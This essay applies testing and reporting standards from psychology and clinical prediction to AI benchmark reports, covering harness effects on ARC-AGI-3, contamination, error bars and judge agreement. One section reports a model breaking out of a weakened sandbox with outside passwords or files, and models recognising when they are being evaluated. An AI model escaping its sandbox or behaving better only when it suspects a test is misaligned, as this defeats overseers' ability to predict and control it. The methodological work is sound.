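The cooperative agent's score of 92 comes from many games. Suppose its developer ran 500, all with the same version of one model. That is a sample of 500 games but only one test taker, like giving one applicant the questionnaire 500 times and wiping their memory after each session. More games would make this agent's average more precise, since results vary between runs, but they would provide no information about any other agent.

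The score therefore describes a narrow population, the games that this version would play with the same instructions, settings and partners. If the developer drew the starting numbers and the wording of each game at random from a defined set, the result extends to the rest of that set. The score doesn't cover the next version of the model, even if the developer sells both under one name.

The score depends on the agent's partners. If the other three participants were copies of the same model, the score measures how the agent behaves towards copies of itself. At the help desk it would work with human staff and with other firms' agents, some of which might take more than their share. An agent that always shows restraint with its own copies could stop doing so after an unfamiliar partner takes too much just once.

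A claim about AI agents in general needs a sample of different agents, so the sample size is the number of models the researchers tested, however many times they ran each one. Five versions of one company's model probably share much of their training, so they provide weaker evidence for such a claim than five models from unrelated companies.

Researchers should take the same care in describing the people they compare an AI system with. In March 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people beat each game, after the designers had revised or removed games that were too difficult. The 100% is therefore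 the combined result of a group of people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The benchmark's scoring depends on an even narrower group. About 500 members of the public took part, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so anyone who got stuck is excluded. A model that beats the baseline has used fewer actions than the typical person who succeeded, which is harder than beating the typical person who tried. ARC Prize discloses this, so a careful reader can make the distinction.

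Runs of an AI system can drop out of an analysis, as human participants can. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report how participants moved through a study, from entry to analysis, and why any were omitted. Suppose the developer of the cooperative agent started 550 games of 20 rounds each and discarded 50 because the agent's answers were unreadable or the program timed out. In the remaining 500 games, the agent showed restraint in 9,200 of 10,000 rounds, which gives the score of 92. Counting every round of the discarded games as a failure would lower the score to about 84, and counting every round as a success would raise it to about 93.

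A reader can work out that range only if the report gives the number of games started. The reasons games were omitted also matter. Omitting games lost to a power cut at the data centre is harmless, because the power cut has nothing to do with cooperation. But if the program tended to crash when the pool collapsed, discarding the crashed games would remove the agent's greediest behaviour from the results.

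### How much the setup can change a score

Under Standard 1.10, when validity evidence includes statistical analyses of test results, researchers should describe the testing conditions in enough detail for users to judge whether the findings are relevant to their own situation. They should also point out any feature of the study that probably differs from normal use and could plausibly affect performance. AERA, APA and NCME give examples such as the test takers' motivation and preparation, the time allowed, and whether people took the test online alone or in a supervised room.

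For an AI system, much of this depends on the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model. The harness controls which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between requests, and it manages long conversations.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how a harness can lower a model's score. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics scored 7.8% on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. Its researchers examined the attempts and found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see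 its earlier moves.

OpenAI then ran the public games with its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is specific enough to test, and ARC Prize's results with the next model support it.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two setups. Its standard harness at the time let a model select which notes to carry forward. The other setup, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

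| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. On the standard harness, it changed the score by up to 45 points, and more effort did not always raise it. The model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A report that named the harness but not the effort setting would therefore omit little that affected the adapter results, but it would leave out a major influence on the standard-harness results. Nobody could have known this in advance, which is a good reason to report every setting routinely.

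The usual summary of these results, 62.7% against 99.9%, compares the best score in each column, though these come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 points when both setups use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. Taking the best of six results also slightly overstates a model's performance, because some of the differences between neighbouring settings may be chance.

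OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup in that sentence. The Next Web criticised the company for this, noting that ARC Prize had published both numbers on the day of the launch. But The Next Web overcorrected in its headline, which credited the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two kinds of help, though on the public games and not the set that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% presumably comes from the model.

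The gap persisted in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize. A team called Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). This does not show that the team's system is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because entrants built whole systems for the contest, while the standard setup gives a general-purpose model a minimal interface.

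ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test setup people should rely on. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings used in its own products, since these best match real use. Standard 1.10 supports OpenAI if the claim is about how the product will perform for customers, because ARC Prize's harness departs from normal operation in a way that clearly affects the score. ARC Prize's choice makes sense if the claim is about how models from different companies compare under one fixed interface. Even so, the same interface can affect models unequally if one company trained its model to rely on remembered reasoning and another did not.

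ARC Prize has decided to publish both results from now on, with each condition labelled. This is better than choosing one, and it gives readers only one more column to read.

Test conditions matter even more for a low score than for a high one when the question is whether a system is dangerous. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. A reader who took this as the limit of what OpenAI's models could do in unfamiliar settings could not have known how much of the failure came from lost memory. For the same reason, a developer who reports that a model cannot help with a cyberattack should describe how hard the testers tried to get it to help, including the tools they gave it and any extra training. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let the model write and run its own code. It warns that those results describe the model together with its tools, and that the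 people who took the test had no such help.

### What the developer of the cooperative agent would write down

For the pool game, a report that met these requirements might state the following:

| What to state | Nearest rule for studies of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Standard 1.8; TRIPOD+AI item 5b | The version of 3 October, tested 6–9 October, before release |
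| System prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | Standard 1.10 | Full text, including the line "You are a considerate teammate" |
| Partners in the game | Standard 1.10 | Three copies of the same model |
| Tools and surrounding software | Standard 1.10, on the mode of administration | No calculator; the agent keeps its notes from earlier rounds |
| Sampling settings (how random the output is) and reasoning effort | Standard 1.10, on conditions such as time allowed | The default randomness; high effort |
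| Runs started and scored, with reasons for exclusions | Standard 1.8; TRIPOD+AI items 11, 20a and 21 | 550 started, 500 scored; 31 unreadable, 19 timed out |
| Effort spent on raising the score | Standard 1.10, on prior preparation | Six prompts tried on 50 practice games, and the best one kept |
| Overlap between test and training data | TRIPOD+AI items 12a and 16 | No exact copies found; descriptions of similar games are common |

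The whole table would fit on half a page of a system card. The second row alone could change how the score is interpreted, because if an agent has just read an instruction to be considerate, its score partly reflects that it follows instructions. If the help desk would use a different prompt in deployment, the company would not learn much from the 92.

Some developers keep their system prompts confidential. Standard 1.8 allows limits on disclosure, but its example is privacy law, which protects test takers. Protecting a product is a weaker reason for withholding information, and a short description of what the prompt asks for would reveal little to competitors.

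### Test items in the training data

A prediction model can look more accurate than it is when researchers test it on data they used to develop it. Collins and colleagues therefore define evaluation data as separate from any data used to train the model, tune it or choose among versions, with no patient in both sets. Researchers must report how they divided the data and how the two sets differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome.

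In tests of language models, the test items take the place of the patients. Companies train these models on text that includes much of the public web, where benchmark questions and their solutions often appear. Researchers call the overlap between training text and test items contamination. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer from memory, and its score then reflects a mix of familiar and new items that may not resemble the user's own work.

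*Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined the practices of 30 developers and found that only nine gave outsiders some way to assess the overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine had released their training data openly, and the other five had published their method of checking along with the results. The count is old by the standards of the field and covers only one of the eight conditions in the table, so it does not show how complete reports are today.

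A useful statement about test items in the training data would include how the developer searched for them, the share found, and the model's score on the rest. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no exact copies doesn't rule out that the training data contained the items in another form. Outsiders usually can't repeat the search, because the training data is private.

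The rule about tuning is easier to overlook. If the cooperative agent's developer had tried its six prompts on the 500 scored games and reported the best result, the games would have served for both tuning and evaluation, even though the model never saw them in training. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had a mild form of this risk because its researchers studied the model's failures and then reported the improvement on the public games. But they switched on settings that ChatGPT already used, which left little room to fit the harness to those games. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on a set that it calls semi-private, and the adapter produced a large gain there too.

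Collins and colleagues also want evaluation data to represent the people for whom doctors will use the model. New test items can be very unrepresentative. The ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to be unfamiliar, but ARC Prize acknowledges that their fixed rules and definite goals do not represent the complexity of the real world. A benchmark of real help desk tickets would closely resemble help desk work, but it might well have appeared in the training data.

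### When the test taker suspects a test

As with the pool game, a test taker that recognises a test of behaviour may behave better than it normally would, a problem that puzzles mostly don't have. Under Standard 1.10, researchers should point out this kind of departure from normal use. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when an AI system recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic reported a case of it in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company placed the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, whose barriers had been deliberately weakened. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. It also stated more often than other recent Claude models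 that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the model respects limits better, that it is better at spotting tests, or both. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate, 3.3%, and presumably voiced suspicion less often, so a model can apparently reach a low rate without voicing as much suspicion. This favours the first explanation only slightly, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

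Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't may not help much. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, tested a pre-release version of the model and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the model considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief, but it leaves only 4% of cases for comparison, and those may differ in other ways. A better study would run the same scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and others with as few as possible, and report the results for each.

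Hiring tests have a similar problem. SIOP's *Principles* warn that applicants may distort their answers to personality questionnaires and similar measures, and suggest telling applicants not to misrepresent themselves or checking their answers where possible. Some test makers also include a "lie scale", a set of statements that almost nobody could honestly endorse, such as "I have never been annoyed with a colleague". SIOP thinks correcting scores with such a scale is unlikely to make them more valid. That is a reason to doubt any plan to adjust an AI system's score by how often it voices suspicion. That frequency may depend as much on how much of its reasoning the model writes out as on what it suspects.

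SIOP's other remedies do not work well for AI models. Telling applicants that the company will check references gives them a reason to be honest, but a similar warning in a model's prompt is evidence that the model is probably being tested.

Applicants also know that they are taking a test both in the study and in ordinary hiring. If the help desk uses a predictive design with real applicants, the relationship it measures already includes any exaggeration, so the questionnaire might predict the ratings quite well even if many applicants exaggerated. For an AI system, the test is artificial and deployment is supposed to be the real situation, so readers can't assume that a rate such as 3.1% in the test will hold in deployment. Finding out what the rate predicts would require measuring the same behaviour in deployment.

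## Reporting measurement error and agreement between scorers

An applicant might score 150 on the help desk's questionnaire on Monday and 144 on Thursday without having become less cooperative. If six points can decide whether someone gets a job offer, the company needs to know how often scores change that much by chance. In Chapter 2 of the 2014 *Standards*, AERA, APA and NCME call for evidence of reliability for each intended use of a score (Standard 2.0), and they expect higher reliability where a decision is hard to reverse.

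### What counts as repeating the test

How consistent scores look depends on what differs between the measurements being compared. If the company gives the same 40 statements again a week later, it will pick up changes in applicants' mood, but not the effect of which statements happened to be chosen for the questionnaire. Comparing the odd-numbered statements with the even-numbered ones from a single sitting will show the effect of the choice of statements, but not changes in mood from week to week.

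Developers should state the range of repetitions over which they are evaluating reliability and why they chose it (Standard 2.1), and should not use a figure for one kind of error in place of a figure for another (Standard 2.6). SIOP's *Principles* similarly require reports to identify which sources of error a reliability figure covers. Under Standard 2.19, it is unacceptable to report only that a test's reliability is .90. An adequate statement would add, for instance, that the figure is the correlation between scores on two forms of the test that 400 tenth-grade students took on successive days, and would describe the students.

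A reliability coefficient, such as .90, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among test takers. It tends to be higher in a varied group than in a uniform one, and it has no meaning for a single test taker. A report on one AI agent can instead give a standard error, which is roughly how far the agent's score would typically move if someone repeated the test. Generalizability theory, one of the three main theories that Lee and Harris (2025) cover in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, divides the total error among sources such as items, occasions and raters.

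### Twenty scenarios, ten runs each

Suppose the developer of the cooperative agent writes 20 workplace scenarios and runs the agent 10 times in each. The agent cooperates in 140 of the 200 runs, or 70%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would be about 64% to 76%.

But runs of the same scenario resemble one another. An agent that shares the credit in a story about a product launch will probably share it again the next time it gets that story. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs per scenario, a cooperation rate of *p*, and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, the formula becomes:

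SE = √( p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

If ρ is 0.5, the part in square brackets is 5.5 and the standard error rises to 7.6 points. The interval then runs from about 55% to 85%, and the 200 runs contain about as much information as 36 independent runs.

Extra runs of the same scenarios hardly reduce the standard error. With 100 runs in each of the 20 scenarios, the developer would have 2,000 results and a standard error of 7.3 points. A single run in each of 200 different scenarios would reduce it to 3.2 points.

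The standard error of 7.6 points is right if the developer's claim is about workplace scenarios of this kind in general. If the claim covers only these 20 scenarios, the choice of scenarios is no longer a source of error, and the remaining variation between runs gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The original 3.2 is too small for the broad claim and too large for the narrow one. The practical reason for Standard 2.1 is that nobody can choose the right formula until the developer has said what would count as repeating the test.

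An average also hides which scenarios an agent fails in. One agent might cooperate 70% of the time in every scenario, while another always cooperates in 14 scenarios and never in the other six. The company could keep the second agent out of those six situations, but it would have to expect the first to fail sometimes in any situation. It could tell which kind of agent it had from a table showing the cooperation rate in each of the 20 scenarios.

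Measurement error matters most near a threshold. If the company accepts only agents that cooperate in at least 75% of runs, an agent with a true rate of 70% would pass about one test in four, assuming new scenarios each time and a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. It would get the same result on two such tests only about 62% of the time. For tests that sort people into categories, Standard 2.16 calls for a similar estimate, the percentage of test takers who would be placed in the same category if tested twice. An AI developer that uses a test score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards has the same reason to report this estimate.

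### Error bars in AI evaluation reports

Much of the current advice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger imaginary set and recommends printing the standard error beneath each score. When questions come in related groups, it recommends adjusting the standard error for the grouping and reporting the number of groups.

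That adjustment can be large. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one set of results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 after the adjustment. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages. It rose by only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test, so readers can't infer the size of the adjustment from the type of test.

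Comparisons between two models need an error estimate of their own. Standard 2.4 requires one whenever an interpretation emphasises the difference between two scores, and Miller shows why with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Benchmark | Galleon's lead over Dreadnought | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 questions) | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (164 questions) | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
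| MGSM (2,500 questions) | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only difference that chance cannot easily explain, although someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought, which leads on the other two benchmarks. These intervals come from comparing the models question by question, which usually estimates the difference more precisely than comparing their averages, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Outsiders can make that comparison only if developers publish results for individual questions, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores.

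Miller also warns against making a model's output less random just to steady its score. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time may always get it right once the randomness is off, and one that is correct 40% of the time may always get it wrong. Repeated runs then give the same result, but the model being tested behaves differently from the one people will use. Scores also vary more from question to question, and more runs can't reduce that variation.

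Most benchmark papers have not followed advice of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that the 445 papers they reviewed rarely used statistical tests, though most of those papers predate Miller's. Dror and colleagues had already found in 2018 that papers on language processing routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests.

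Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps, and a small early difference can send two runs in different directions. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers still run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it completed. The study ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A configuration's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on the run. Turning the randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the study's estimate that researchers need about 9 runs to detect a real improvement of two points and about 36 to detect one of a single point, a size of gain that developers often announce.

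Some recent papers report their uncertainty well. *PaperCritic* (2026) introduces a small model that reviews the soundness of scientific papers. The model scored 5.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.75 to +12.6, so the lead could be due to chance. *PaperCritic* reports this interval and states that it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test papers, because each model ran once.

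*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with just 37 questions, reports its two main sources of error separately. Variation between runs had a standard deviation of 0.08, and the small number of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15. The combined error is 0.17, because independent errors add as squares. Readers can see from the separate figures that adding questions would reduce the total error more than repeating the runs.

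Conference rules may be encouraging this. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, which is almost exactly SIOP's rule. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting illness from speech, responds to the same checklist that its intervals reflect the limited size of the test set but not variation from training, because training each model several times would have cost too much. Readers can allow for a disclosed gap like this much more easily than for an error bar whose meaning is unknown.

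### Right once and right every time

AI researchers often use "reliability" differently from psychologists. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. A psychologist would call those scores highly consistent, but nobody would call the agent reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliable" to describe a model that consistently gives correct answers.

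Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on their benchmark of 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers scored each model both on single attempts and on whether it succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistency, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

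A model that succeeds on 97% of tries, with errors that fall at random, would get four tries in a row right about 89% of the time. If it instead failed every time on the same 3% of prompts and never on the rest, it would get four in a row right on 97% of prompts. The single-try score is the same in both cases, so developers need to report consistency separately. They also need to report the number of attempts, because a model that sometimes fails will look less consistent the more attempts it makes at each prompt.

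Each family began with a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and the reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. This is a reasonable way to search for weaknesses, but it makes failures more common than in a random sample of easy questions, so the 86% does not estimate how often the tested models handle easy questions in general. The selection may also put the five models used for it at a disadvantage.

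The stricter score may still be more useful for a help desk. An agent that handles a routine request correctly 97 times in 100 will fail some customers every day if it takes a few hundred calls a day.

### When someone has to judge the answers

Scoring can introduce error because whether an agent "cooperated" in a long transcript is often a matter of judgement, and two readers may disagree. Under Standard 1.9, researchers who rely on judges should describe how they selected them, along with the judges' qualifications, experience, training and instructions. The report should also state whether the judges worked independently and how closely they agreed. If the judges discussed their ratings, readers need to know whether the agreement figure is based on ratings from before or after the discussion.

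RAGEE, the checklist for studies of violence risk, also lists agreement between assessors as an item to report. Agreement matters too among the supervisors who rate the help desk's new employees, because their ratings serve as the criterion.

Percentage agreement, the simplest figure, can mislead. Suppose two judges read 100 transcripts and each labels 90 of them cooperative:

| | Judge B: cooperative | Judge B: uncooperative |
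|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: cooperative** | 85 | 5 |
| **Judge A: uncooperative** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90%, which sounds excellent. But two judges who handed out "cooperative" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of transcripts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

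A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because the judges often disagreed about the uncooperative transcripts. At least one judge flagged 15 of them, but both flagged only five.

Kappa is also flawed, because it depends heavily on how common each label is. If each judge had called half the transcripts cooperative, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The best solution is to print all four counts, which take up little space.

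The disagreement matters more for some uses of the scores than for others. Both judges put the overall cooperation rate at 90%, so a company that wants only the average could use either. But a safety team that wants to investigate each uncooperative episode would get quite different lists from the two judges.

Developers now often use a language model as the judge. By analogy with Standard 1.9, they should name the model and its version, print its instructions, and report how often it agrees with people on a sample of the same transcripts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting how well AI judges agree with humans and with each other, and how much the results change with the judge's prompt. Agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence, because they probably make the same mistakes.

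*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows that grading can be consistent without being correct. When the researchers repeated the automated grading of 9,342 stored answers, every label came out the same. They also checked 71 answers graded as failures against the images and reference answers, and upheld only 63 of the labels. They had picked cases in which one grading error would change a question's result, so the rate does not apply to all the answers. Still, reporting only the perfect repeatability would have given readers too much confidence in the grades. AERA, APA and NCME make the same distinction when they class a wrong answer key as a systematic error, which reduces validity without making scores less consistent.

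Human judges can also be unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams that use two language-model agents, cites a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded computing work with a shared marking guide. Agreement among them was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already graded. When people agree this poorly, a low agreement figure for an AI judge may be due to the marking guide. Developers should therefore report how well the human judges agreed with one another on the same transcripts, so readers can tell whether the AI judge does worse than a second person would.

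Standard 2.7 adds that researchers should separate inconsistent judging from inconsistent behaviour by the test taker. For the cooperative agent, the developer could have two judges score the same 200 transcripts, then have one of them score 200 new runs of the same scenarios. Disagreement over the first set would come from the judges. If the developer only reported how one judge's scores on the old runs compared with the other's on the new runs, readers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the agent or the judging.

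## Defining and measuring the outcome to be predicted

When a questionnaire fails to predict job performance, the cause may be a poor measure of performance. The help desk compares questionnaire scores with supervisors' teamwork ratings, but a supervisor can misjudge an employee, just as a judge in an AI evaluation can misread a transcript. A study of prediction therefore needs evidence about the criterion, here the ratings, as well as the test. AERA, APA and NCME leave the choice of criterion to the test's users, such as a firm's managers.

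### Four ways a criterion can fail

Under Standard 1.17, researchers who rely on a relationship between scores and a criterion should report how suitable the criterion is and how well they measured it. That includes any outside influence that could favour or disadvantage an identifiable group. At the help desk, supervisors might mark down part-time staff for rarely covering during outages, even though those staff were not on shift at the time.

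SIOP's *Principles* assess a criterion on its relevance, deficiency, contamination and reliability. A relevant criterion reflects behaviour or results that matter in the job. Suppose the help desk chose calls closed per hour as its criterion because its phone system already counts them. Employees who stop to help colleagues close fewer calls, so the most cooperative staff might get the lowest performance scores, and high scores on a good questionnaire about cooperativeness would seem to predict bad performance.

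A deficient criterion leaves out something important. Supervisors who work only days never see the notes the evening shift leaves for the night shift, so their ratings would miss much of the teamwork in this job.

Contamination means something irrelevant affects the criterion. The worst case is when a supervisor sees the questionnaire scores before rating employees. If a high score leads her to expect good teamwork and rate generously, the scores will predict the ratings even if they have nothing to do with anyone's behaviour. The company can prevent this by keeping the scores from supervisors until they have submitted their ratings.

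Two supervisors may rate the same employee differently, and this unreliability usually makes a test look less predictive than it is. Averaging several supervisors' ratings reduces the problem, but it would not remove the contamination if all the supervisors had seen the test scores.

SIOP holds that a criterion study isn't feasible unless the employer has, or can develop, a relevant, reliable and uncontaminated criterion. A company whose supervisors barely see their staff should therefore fix the ratings first or rely on another kind of evidence, because nobody could interpret a correlation calculated from the bad ratings.

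Standard 1.16 covers any other variable that researchers compare with test scores. They should explain why they chose it, give evidence of what it measures, and point out anything that could make the two measures agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. For example, if applicants fill in two cooperativeness questionnaires in one sitting, the scores will agree partly because the wish to look good raises both.

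### Predictive, concurrent and retrospective studies

SIOP also tells researchers not to present concurrent results as predictive. If the help desk tested only current staff, it couldn't report that the questionnaire predicts how applicants will behave six months after hiring. According to AERA, APA and NCME, a predictive study keeps the time gap and other features of the real decision. They consider concurrent studies particularly useful for diagnosis and for trying out a new way to measure something that already has an accepted measure.

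Studies of violence risk often use a third design, which is retrospective. Researchers take old prison or hospital files, score each person with a risk assessment as though on the day of release, and then look up what the person did afterwards. This saves years of waiting but can introduce hindsight bias, because a researcher who knows that someone went on to attack a neighbour may see more signs of risk in the file.

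The remedy is blinding, which means hiding the predictors from whoever assesses the outcome, and the outcome from whoever measures the predictors. In TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report any steps they took to blind either measurement. Outcome assessment isn't blinded when the supervisor has seen the scores, nor is predictor measurement when the researcher already knows the outcome.

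Collins and colleagues also ask researchers to define the outcome clearly and to give its time horizon, which is the period the prediction covers. Researchers should explain why they chose the outcome, how and when they assessed it, and whether they assessed it in the same way across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment requires judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. The report should also state when follow-up ended and how many people did and did not have the outcome.

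RAGEE has similar items suited to violence risk. Singh and colleagues ask researchers to report whether the study was prospective or retrospective, the length of follow-up, which events counted as the outcome, and where the information came from. They also ask about time at risk. Someone who spends eight months of a one-year follow-up in prison has only four months in which to offend in the community, and counting that person as nonviolent for a full year would make a low-risk rating look better supported than it is.

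### Arrest, charge or conviction

To see how much these choices matter, suppose that 1,000 people leave prison and a risk assessment labels 200 of them high risk. Researchers then count violent offences in police and court records. The figures are invented:

| What counts as the outcome | Within one year: high risk | Within one year: others | Within five years: high risk | Within five years: others |
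|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 25% | 10% | 55% | 30% |
| Charge | 18% | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| Conviction | 8% | 2% | 30% | 12% |

Every cell covers the same people, labels and behaviour, yet one report could state that more than half of the high-risk group reoffended, and another that 92% of them did not. The comparison between groups also changes. High-risk people are four times as likely as the others to be convicted within a year, but less than twice as likely to be arrested within five years.

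All three outcomes have drawbacks. Police arrest some people who did nothing and make more arrests where they patrol more, and both contaminate arrest as a criterion. If officers can see the risk label and watch the high-risk group more closely, the label will help produce the arrests it predicts. Convictions avoid some of these problems but leave out offences that nobody reported or that prosecutors couldn't prove. Convictions also take time, so a one-year count of them misses many offences that a one-year count of arrests includes. For example, someone who commits an assault in the eleventh month will rarely have a conviction by the twelfth.

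AI developers face the same choice. If an agent tries to open files it has no permission to read, they could count every attempt, including those a filter stops, only the successful attempts, or only those that harmed somebody. The rates could differ as much as those in the table, so a figure for "unauthorised actions" is hard to interpret unless developers state what they counted.

### What AI developers compare test scores with

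Developers report many AI scores, including the cooperative agent's 92, without an outside comparison. This is a fault only if the developer uses the score to predict something, for example that the agent will cooperate at work.

Other researchers compare one test with another. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT. An OpenAI model judged how often each model misbehaved. For 11 of the models, Sheahan and Carroll could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

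The agreement is remarkable because the two tests are so different. WildChat conversations are mostly short and ordinary, and 3% of the sample was just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a broad tendency towards safety that extends to serious cases, or that common failures, such as inventing facts, may account for much of Petri's overall score. They don't know which explanation is right, and the ranking doesn't show which. Under Standard 1.16, this is a comparison between two measures of similar things, and it doesn't show whether either one predicts what a model does for its users.

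A similar limit applies to studies that give a model a personality questionnaire and compare its answers with its behaviour. If the behaviour comes from another artificial task, such as the pool game, the study compares two tests, usually in a concurrent design. A model that recognises both as tests might give the approved answer and make the approved move, and the two would then agree because it recognised the tests. The questionnaire answers could also disagree with the moves in the game and still predict the model's behaviour at a help desk, though that seems unlikely and only records from the help desk would show it.

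*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a more realistic simulation that OpenAI built from its own traffic. The researchers take real conversations with the company's current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, then labels the reply for misbehaviour. Because the requests are genuine, little about them suggests a test. A detector classified 5.1% of GPT-5.2's simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of its real ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

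Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. The team used a language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Without extra help, another model mistook the simulated sessions for real ones 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and other aids. A rate of 50% would mean that the other model could not distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. However, the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against that same model, so a different model might be better at detecting the simulations.

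Developers need to check even a convincing simulation against the real outcome, because using the simulation itself as the criterion would hide its errors. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own ChatGPT conversations through the same model, which should have reproduced its real rates of misbehaviour. The simulated rates were far off for some kinds of misbehaviour, apparently because the simulation ran on different software from the product.

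### Forecasts checked against deployment

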